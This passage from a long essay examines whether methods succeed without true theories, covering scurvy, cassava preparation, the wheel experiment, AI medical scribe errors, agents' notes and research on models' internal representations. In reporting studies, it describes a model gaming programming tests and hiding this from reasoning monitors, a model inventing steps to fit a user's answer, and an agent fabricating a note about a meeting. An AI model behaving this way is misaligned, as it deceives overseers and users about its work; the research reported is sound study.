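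Acting on a true theory did similar harm to infants. In the late nineteenth century, parents increasingly fed babies cow's milk, which they heated to prevent infection. Heating did prevent infection, but it also destroyed the little vitamin C in the milk, and infant scurvy became more common as the heating became more thorough.

The navy could have kept its cure without knowing about vitamin C by following a rule to keep using the same lemons, prepared in the same way. But someone who doesn't know why a method works can't tell which of its details matter, so any change made to save money risks making it fail. The safest policy is to change nothing, and some societies have done roughly that.

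### Cassava and faithful copying

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid before anyone drinks it, but let the solids sit for two more days before baking them. The process takes days of work and removes nearly all the poison.

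A cook who wanted to save time would probably decide that most of these steps were pointless, because boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. But the boiled roots still contain a smaller dose of cyanide, which does its damage over years, and by then few people would connect the illness with a skipped step. Henrich argues that the method lasts because people copy all of it from those around them and don't trust their own judgement about which steps they need. Families that keep the full method stay healthier, and other people tend to copy those who do well. Over generations, useful steps can accumulate this way without anyone knowing what they are for.

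Henrich also asked women in Fiji about a custom that forbids eating certain fish during pregnancy, including sharks and moray eels. These fish can carry a toxin that is dangerous to an unborn child. Many of the women had no explanation for the custom, but some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. This explanation looks like confabulation, and it does no harm as long as the women avoid the right fish. But it would mislead anyone who used it to judge whether a new species was safe, since a smooth-skinned fish can be just as toxic.

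This kind of selection is slow and doesn't always succeed. The Portuguese brought cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian way of preparing it. Henrich notes that long-term cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

But nobody recorded how the Tukanoans' method arose, so it is hard to rule out that some of its inventors understood part of it. For instance, they might have noticed that the bitter liquid made people ill and developed the method from that observation. Psychologists and anthropologists have therefore tried to watch people improve a technology in the laboratory, where they can test what the people understand at each stage.

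### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Its speed depended on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. A wheel spins up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, which lowers its moment of inertia, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. But moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

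The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, saw the wheel's speed after each one, and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour at the start of the chains to 145.7 at the end. The maximum possible was about 154. The average score on this test of understanding was 4.6 out of 10 at the start and 4.5 at the end.

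In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both the moment of inertia and the centre of mass. Those who inherited a theory about only one of these factors understood it better and the other worse. They had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they rarely saw the effect of anything else.

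François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon objected to the test of understanding. Students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was never correct. The team worried that students may have expected all three answers to be about equally common and chosen "no difference" about a third of the time (*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Springer Nature Communities). The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that this time understanding rose along with speed.

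This criticism is serious but not decisive. A trick answer lowers scores at every point in the chain, so it could hide a small rise in understanding more easily than a large one. And even if understanding rises along with speed, people may learn about the wheel by building better ones, without needing that knowledge to build them.

A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They used the original ten pairs of wheels but dropped the "no difference" option, and test scores still had no relation to the speed of people's wheels. The quality of people's written theories did rise with wheel speed. The team concludes that the test measured the wrong thing, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. They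 may be right, but each participant had also read the previous one's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories could be copying.

Even in the original results, the students improved the technology with some understanding of it, since they did better than chance on the test from the start. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a critic, Morin, who points out that they didn't tinker at random and avoided arrangements that were bad in every way. Good hunches presumably saved them a lot of time, because each chain had only 25 tries and there were over 20,000 arrangements. The original experiment supports the claim that a method can get much better while its users' understanding stays about as poor.

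A later experiment tests premise 1 more directly, because the researchers supplied the false theory themselves. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people the same task, each working alone. Some received a correct theory of the wheel, some a partly correct one, some a misleading one and some none. People given the misleading theory still made their wheels faster, though they apparently improved more slowly than the others, and their final wheels did about as well as those of people given no theory. People given the correct theory did better. Nobody who started without a theory came up with the misleading one, but 30 per cent of the people who were given it still wrote it down at the end, having improved their wheels without finding out that it was wrong.

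### What success without a true theory requires

Premise 1 is true, and the partial truth of false theories explains only some of the cases. It explains Semmelweis and Chadwick, who followed a smell that often accompanied the real cause. The misleading theory of the wheel left out both of the things that mattered, yet people who held it made progress because they could see each result. Similarly, custom protects the Fijian women whether or not the story about rough skin contains any truth.

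A theory based on a cue works only where the cue and the cause occur together, and people relying on the theory can't use it to tell when the two have separated. The Admiralty was misled by acidity into seeing limes as an improvement on lemons, just as London's officials were pleased when houses stopped smelling.

People who rely on trial and error need to see their failures soon. The students saw the speed of their wheel at once, and Semmelweis saw deaths within days and corrected his method within months. Scurvy took months to appear, and the navy needed more than half a century to find its mistake. Software can run trials far faster than people can, but only where it receives the results. When the harm takes years to appear, as with cassava, a method can still survive if people copy it exactly, but the plant, the poison and the way of life must then stay much the same for generations.

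People also have to be able to survive the failures and learn from them. Semmelweis learned that living patients could be a source of infection because eleven women died, and he still had a clinic where he could change the rules. Someone who already knew about bacteria would have washed with chlorine after examining the woman with cancer, without needing the deaths as evidence.

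## Taking notes without understanding them

Note-taking is a harder case for premise 1 than disinfection. Antiseptic kills bacteria whatever the nurse believes about it, but a note of a meeting or a medical visit is good only if it reports what people said and keeps the parts that matter, and both depend on what the words mean. A tape recorder avoids this difficulty by keeping everything, but a note has to leave most things out. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that choosing what to leave out takes judgement, while transcription only has to be faithful to what people said.

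Medical notes provide the best evidence, because researchers have compared many of them with recordings of the visits. An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note. The doctor then has to correct and sign the draft.

### What scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or no scribe. Doctors given Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5 per cent compared with those who had no scribe, while DAX Copilot made no clear difference. The doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more time. Both scribe groups also reported lighter workloads and less exhaustion, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

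A larger study, without random assignment, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* adds that the reduction was three times as large for clinicians who used a scribe in most of their visits, but work outside office hours didn't change significantly.

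These savings are modest. But correcting a bad draft takes time, so doctors would save almost no time if most drafts were bad, unless they signed them without reading them.

### How often the notes are wrong

In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, judged 356 notes drafted by their AI scribe, usually on the day of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of the drafts left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5 per cent contained something invented. About two-thirds had no fault. But 5.3 per cent had an error that the doctor thought could do serious harm if left uncorrected, such as an instruction, never given by the doctor, to start taking aspirin. The doctors were volunteers working from memory, so they may have missed some errors.

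*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a later audit that didn't rely on memory, put 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 31.3 per cent of the notes. Two doctors checked separate samples of the surviving errors; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12.

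Some of these errors are strange. Two of the scribes reported physical examinations of patients who had only spoken to the doctor by phone. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected himself to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded that the thumb splint had been fitted.

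The overall rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues took about a fifth of the notes and had the same model review the same possible errors under two instructions. When the model was told to reject any possible error it could defensibly reject, 27.8 per cent of the notes still had at least one. When it was told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 96.5 per cent did. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single error rate for scribes or to rank products using figures from different studies.

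Ontario's auditor general reported similar problems. All 20 scribes in the auditor's report had at least one issue and 45 per cent fabricated content, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). CP24 (2026) reports that most recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed in the test conversation. A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objects that the tests used scribes from 2024 and that newer ones are better. They may well be, but Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes in August 2026 and still found wrong drugs and invented facts.

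### How good human notes are

People's notes have many errors too. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes, which interns usually write. The notes left out 28.3 per cent of the points that mattered most for the patient's care and got another 4.1 per cent wrong. The best intern recorded 88.9 per cent of these points correctly and the worst 35.5 per cent. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note reads "denies nausea or vomiting".

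Experienced clinicians also write down things that didn't happen. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared 49 notes with recordings of the visits and found that nearly half contained information that the recordings should have confirmed but didn't. The researchers suspect the cause is templates, which fill a note with standard findings that the clinician may forget to check.

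These studies count points or notes by different rules, so they can't show whether people or AI scribes do better. That comparison requires both to write up the same visits. Researchers at the American Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) puts the largest gap at 23 points on a 50-point scale. Some of the recordings were difficult, and NEJM Clinician mentions accents, background noise and, in one visit, masks.

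*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study by the maker of one scribe, found a smaller gap across 97 visits. Its raters found invented content in 31 per cent of the scribe's notes and 20 per cent of the doctors', according to Fox and colleagues. In both studies the clinicians wrote from recordings for a research project, so they were probably more careful than a tired intern on a ward round. Scribes' notes seem to be worse than those of careful clinicians, but it isn't clear that they are worse than the notes hospitals ordinarily get.

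The human errors also show that a wrong note is weak evidence that its writer didn't understand. The intern surely knew what nausea is and still wrote the opposite of what the patient said, perhaps because of haste or an interruption. Notes that people make from templates can contain errors like the telephone examinations too. Both a template and a scribe may fill in the examination section because medical notes usually have one.

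### Three notes of one visit

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough and a fever. The doctor asks whether she has coughed up blood, and she says no. She mentions that penicillin once made her face swell, so the doctor prescribes doxycycline, a different type of antibiotic. Here are three notes on the visit.

- Cough and fever for four days. No blood in sputum. Allergic to penicillin (facial swelling). Doxycycline for five days.
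- Cough and fever for four days, with blood in sputum. Allergic to penicillin (facial swelling). Doxycycline for five days.
- Cough and fever for four days. No blood in sputum. Doxycycline for five days.

The first note is correct. The second reverses her answer about blood, but it reads just as well, and someone without medical training would see nothing wrong with it. Another doctor might notice a problem, because coughing up blood usually calls for at least a chest X-ray and the note doesn't mention one. But that doctor couldn't tell whether the symptom or the treatment was wrong.

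Every statement in the third note is true. Doxycycline is an ordinary choice for a chest infection, so the prescription doesn't suggest an allergy. A careful doctor may notice that the note doesn't mention allergies and ask about them, but the next doctor to treat her may instead prescribe penicillin. Only someone who was at the visit, or who has the recording or her earlier records, can tell that the note omits her allergy.

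If she had coughed up blood and the note said she hadn't, the second kind of error would be as hard to see as the third, because the symptom and the treatment would fit together. Real scribes make errors like this. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged visits in which an interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. In one visit the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well and had a ringing in one ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe added that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said in either language.

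Absurd errors are often the least dangerous because they are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg" ("plant care"). As scribes improve, they will presumably make fewer obvious mistakes like this, and a larger share of their remaining errors will look plausible.

Comparing the note with a transcript should expose all of these errors, except any in the transcript, but AI models that do the comparing have a similar weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of having a model score a note against its transcript. Given a good note and a copy with something added or altered, the judges scored the bad copy lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time. When the copy was missing a fact instead, they scored it lower only 50 to 63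 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, because an omission leaves no words for the judge to examine. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions.

Doctors may be better at this. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. But to find an omission, a doctor has to recall the visit, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this brings back some of the work the scribe was meant to remove. Nobody knows how reliably doctors find omissions in practice. *From authoring to editing* finds that published studies of scribes measure time and workload but not whether the reviewing doctor catches the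 errors. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed nothing in 14.9 per cent of the notes for which the researchers had editing data, though some of those notes were no doubt fine.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

AI agents also take notes for their own use. A language model's weights don't change while it works on a task, so it can only use information about its progress that is in its input, which has a limited length. The full history of a long task doesn't fit, so the surrounding software has to drop or condense the older material. To let the agent continue the task, either the agent writes down information it is likely to need or a model summarises the recent steps, and the software puts this text back into the input later.

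Notes can also help an agent learn from failure without further training. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues gave an agent household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. After each failed attempt the agent wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Over 12 rounds it solved 130 of 134 tasks, while a similar agent that retried without notes stopped improving about halfway through.

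A false note can mislead an agent at every later step. Small errors add up over any long task, but false notes make this worse because the agent treats its notes as established facts, and the software may have since removed the evidence that would contradict them. The agent acts on the false note and writes further notes that assume it is true, which makes the mistake look well supported. Treloar and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hospital records, where false statements pass from one day to the next when staff copy yesterday's note into today's. An agent may have only its notes, so it may be unable to catch such an error the way a nurse can, by noticing that the patient doesn't match the record.

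One agent that showed both effects played the video game *Pokémon Blue* in 2025. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the game through software that regularly condensed the history into summaries. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the agent finished the game twice, first in 813 hours, while Zhang was still adjusting the software, and then in about 406. Condensing the history also helped because the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans when its input grew very long.

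In the same report, Google describes "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game got into the agent's summary and its list of goals. The agent could become fixed on impossible or irrelevant goals, and the false statements often took a very long time to remove. Some of the agent's false beliefs came from its training. It spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard, as a later remake of the game requires, but there is no tea in the version it was playing. In the second run, Zhang told the model to act like someone who had never played before, and it avoided several such mistakes.

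False notes don't always do harm. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. Its report, *Project Vend*, explains that the agent had to keep notes on things like its cash balance because the shop's full history was too long for its input. At one point the agent began to insist that it was a person who would wear a blazer and tie to deliver goods. It then wrote a note about a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had made it believe this as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Like the story about shark and rough skin in Fiji, the invented meeting happened to support the right behaviour.

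Both models are old now, and newer ones probably write better notes. An agent can also record where each fact came from, so that it can check a note by reopening the file or rerunning the test. This works only if the source still exists and the agent has a reason to doubt the note.

Premise 1 therefore holds for notes only on average. Most of a scribe's drafts are good enough to use, regardless of what the scribe understands. But unlike a slow wheel in the students' experiment, a false note looks the same as a good one until someone acts on it. Only someone who knows the subject or was there can catch it earlier. Scribes still depend on the doctor for this, and an agent working alone from its own notes may have nobody to do it.

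## What models represent and how they explain themselves

The agent that played *Pokémon Blue* spent hours looking for tea because it had a false belief about the game. The agent that ran Anthropic's shop claimed to be a person, then invented a meeting to explain why. People call both errors confabulation, but the first was a false representation that guided what the agent did, while the second was a false explanation of something the agent had already done.

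Premise 2 is that the representations guiding a method need only be good enough for the goal. Only wrong representations test this premise directly, but wrong reports also matter because people often judge a method by how its user explains it.

People give wrong reasons for their choices too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, although all four were identical. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people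 didn't notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face they were given. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation can be a guess. People may still know their own reasons in some cases, though. A shopper who rejects a pair of stockings because it has a hole can presumably say so.

### How a model adds and how it explains adding

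In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer as roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

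The model's actual method works as long as the estimate is close enough. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it must be 95. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the result, but if it is off by much more, the answer will be wrong by ten. This is a very small example of premise 2, with a definite limit on how rough the representation can be.

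The false explanation probably comes from the training text. People have often written about carrying the 1, and the model learned to explain addition by predicting what they wrote. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights towards right answers, and nothing in that process forced its explanation to match its method. This would explain the mismatch without assuming that the model knew its real method and hid it.

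*Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news item on the research, notes that Anthropic's methods capture only part of what happens inside a model. The model might therefore do some carrying that the researchers missed. But they also changed the model's internal states and observed how its outputs changed, which is better evidence than finding a pattern that looks right.

In a second, more worrying example from the same research, the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't compute, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes the model as starting from that answer and then finding steps that led to it. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. Someone who had asked the model to check their answer would have taken these steps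 as confirmation, although the model had based them on that person's own answer.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text is something the model can use while producing the answer. One might therefore expect it to include whatever influenced the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer with the hint present, the hint had very likely influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the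 time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Measured rates of unfaithful reasoning are much lower when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and whether B is further south than A. Some models tended to answer yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed a consistent bias of this kind on 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning on 0.04 per cent. The test detects only influences that lead to contradictory answers, so it misses many others. The same Claude model looks very unreliable on the planted-hint test and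 almost perfect on this one, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how often its reasoning is unfaithful.

Training can also change what a model reports without making it behave much better. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often still cheated but no longer mentioned it. Counting only the admissions would therefore have overstated how much the cheating had declined.

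### A map of Manhattan

To test premise 2 itself, researchers need to know what a model represents, which is easier to check in a small artificial world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented the streets of Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They trained models with the same general design as language models to predict the next turn of a taxi ride, without ever showing them a map. Each ride was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west.

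One model learned from shortest routes, and 97 per cent of the routes it gave between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from taxis that wandered at random, and nearly all of its turns were legal too. The researchers then reconstructed the map that the second model's routes implied. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

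The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they did this on 1 per cent of turns, only about two-thirds of the shortest-route model's rides were still valid. At 10 per cent, almost none were. About half of the wandering model's rides were valid even when they overrode three-quarters of its turns.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the wandering model and found an accurate map, though the model had looked like a clear case of success with an incoherent one. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal state whether the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the state to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. This suggests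 that the model uses the map to choose its turns. The model also tracks the direction of the destination.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's mistakes to errors in tracking the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. After many turns, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the taxi's real position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can override it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. When the researchers artificially strengthened the right pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns.

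Even a person with a perfect map can get lost, and a map reconstructed from that person's route would show strange streets. The map reconstructed from the model's routes was therefore poor evidence about the model's internal map.

The shortest-route model is a better example for premise 2. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard from its internal state, although it had a compass too. Vafa and colleagues had used a different method to read off the taxi's current intersection about 91 per cent of the time, so the model's map is probably patchy rather than missing. The map was good enough to find the shortest route nearly every time, but not to recover when someone forced the taxi off that route. The wandering model had trained on about thirty times as many rides, which reached the same places by many different routes, and its map was much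 better. This fits the critics' suspicion that a wider range of situations requires a more accurate representation. Some researchers have tried to prove this as a theorem.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets accurately before they knew what moved them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity between two bodies, which is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and to comets that pass the sun only once, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

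Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little more, to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search did find Newton's law in the answers of a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

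This test shows what a model learns easily from a limited number of examples. The model may have contained information about forces that the extra training didn't bring out. But if it had been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have learned forces easily.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the model received its data. Each coordinate was represented by one of 7,000 symbols, and the model had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their own models ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make them less sensitive to small errors. A model given 100 past positions then represented orbits something like Kepler did, with internal states that contained an almost perfect record of the ellipse's shape but a less exact one of the force. A model given only the last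 two positions was more like Newton, with an almost perfect record of the force and a less exact one of the ellipse.

The model with the ellipses made better predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are a hundred positions. Kepler's representation is good enough for predicting where a planet will be, and may even be preferable. But it would be little help in predicting what would happen if a second star came near, since the planet would then leave its ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based model could handle such unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

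### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do short sums using what they call a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. This is messier than a single idea like ellipses.

When a model calculates 226 − 68, it uses many neurons, the small units that make up its network. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely as the output. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each gives the right answer a little support, usually along with many wrong ones. The model outputs 158 because that number gets the most support overall.

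To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for a given rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, while accuracy on other sums fell less. The models could still do most of the sums because other rules supported the same answers. When a model got a sum wrong, the researchers found that plenty of rules applied but gave the right answer too little support.

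These models are old and read any number up to a certain size as a single symbol, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models reading one digit at a time might do sums differently. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed a pattern people wouldn't think to look for.

A collection of partial answers can be as good as a proper algorithm. Haiku's estimate and last digit are both partial, but together they can determine the sum exactly. *A Geometric Calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes another such method. To add 6 and 8, a model separately works out the remainder the sum leaves when divided by 2, by 5, by 10 and so on. It represents each remainder as a position on a circle, much as the clock-face network did, and combines the results. The remainders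 for 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit, and remainders for larger divisors can determine the rest. If a model does this accurately, its method is as good as carrying.

Reliability depends on whether the partial answers leave only one possibility. Haiku's method meets this condition if its estimate is close enough, but a bag of heuristics produces whichever answer gets the most support, which isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

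### More orderly representations

Other research has found that models can learn to represent a game board accurately from lists of moves alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. They didn't give the model the rules or show it a board, but they could read the state of each square from its internal activity. When they changed that activity so that it represented a disc as turned over, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

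Such boards can still be incomplete. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to write out the whole board, the results often had errors, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The models seem to have kept "enough of" the board to predict moves, the task they had learned. As with the taxis, training made a difference. In their earlier study, Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on the models. One trained on championship games failed at once, while one trained on artificially generated games continued to make almost entirely legal moves.

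Language models also have organised internal states that affect what they do. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum. This changed how the model described itself. When someone asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

In the model they studied most closely, Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic to a recognisable type of rule. This is encouraging for people who want to find out how models work, but it doesn't show that the models represent the world accurately. A rule can be easy to recognise and still be only a rule of thumb, as with a neuron that supports every answer between 150 and 180.

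Models therefore seem to contain both accurate internal representations and crude rules. Finding one in a model doesn't rule out the other.

### When a model can explain but not do

Haiku can add but describes its method incorrectly, and models can also correctly describe something they can't do. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025 that could all have stated Newton's law. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, though the models hadn't been told that the numbers were forces and had to recognise for themselves that the law applied.

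Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied the gap more systematically in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40 per cent of the time when producing or editing an example, and about 28 per cent of the time when judging whether something was an example. (The published figure for the judging task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't fit the scheme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

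Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people can be misleading when models take them. An exam can test a person with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and also write haikus incorrectly, so asking for the definition is a good test of a person. A model may give the correct definition and still write haikus incorrectly.

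This is a reasonable worry, but the researchers didn't give people the same tasks to see how large the human gap is. They only use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. That argument is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from an internet forum and experts supplied the right answers. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy don't always spot it.

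All seven models are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages from imaginary people who have formal rights that they can't use. A stateless person, for example, may be entitled to go to the police but risk detention by doing so. The messages don't state such obstacles outright, because people rarely explain what they take for granted. A model has to infer the obstacle and give advice that the person can follow. In one case, a doctoral student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban, and a model that misses this might tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

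Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on whether they showed a grasp of the person's situation ("comprehension") and on whether the person could act on the advice ("capability"). All 15 models scored lower on capability than on comprehension, by an average of 24 per cent. The gap ranged from 37 per cent for an old Llama model to 5 per cent for GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 4.41 on comprehension and 4.17 on capability.

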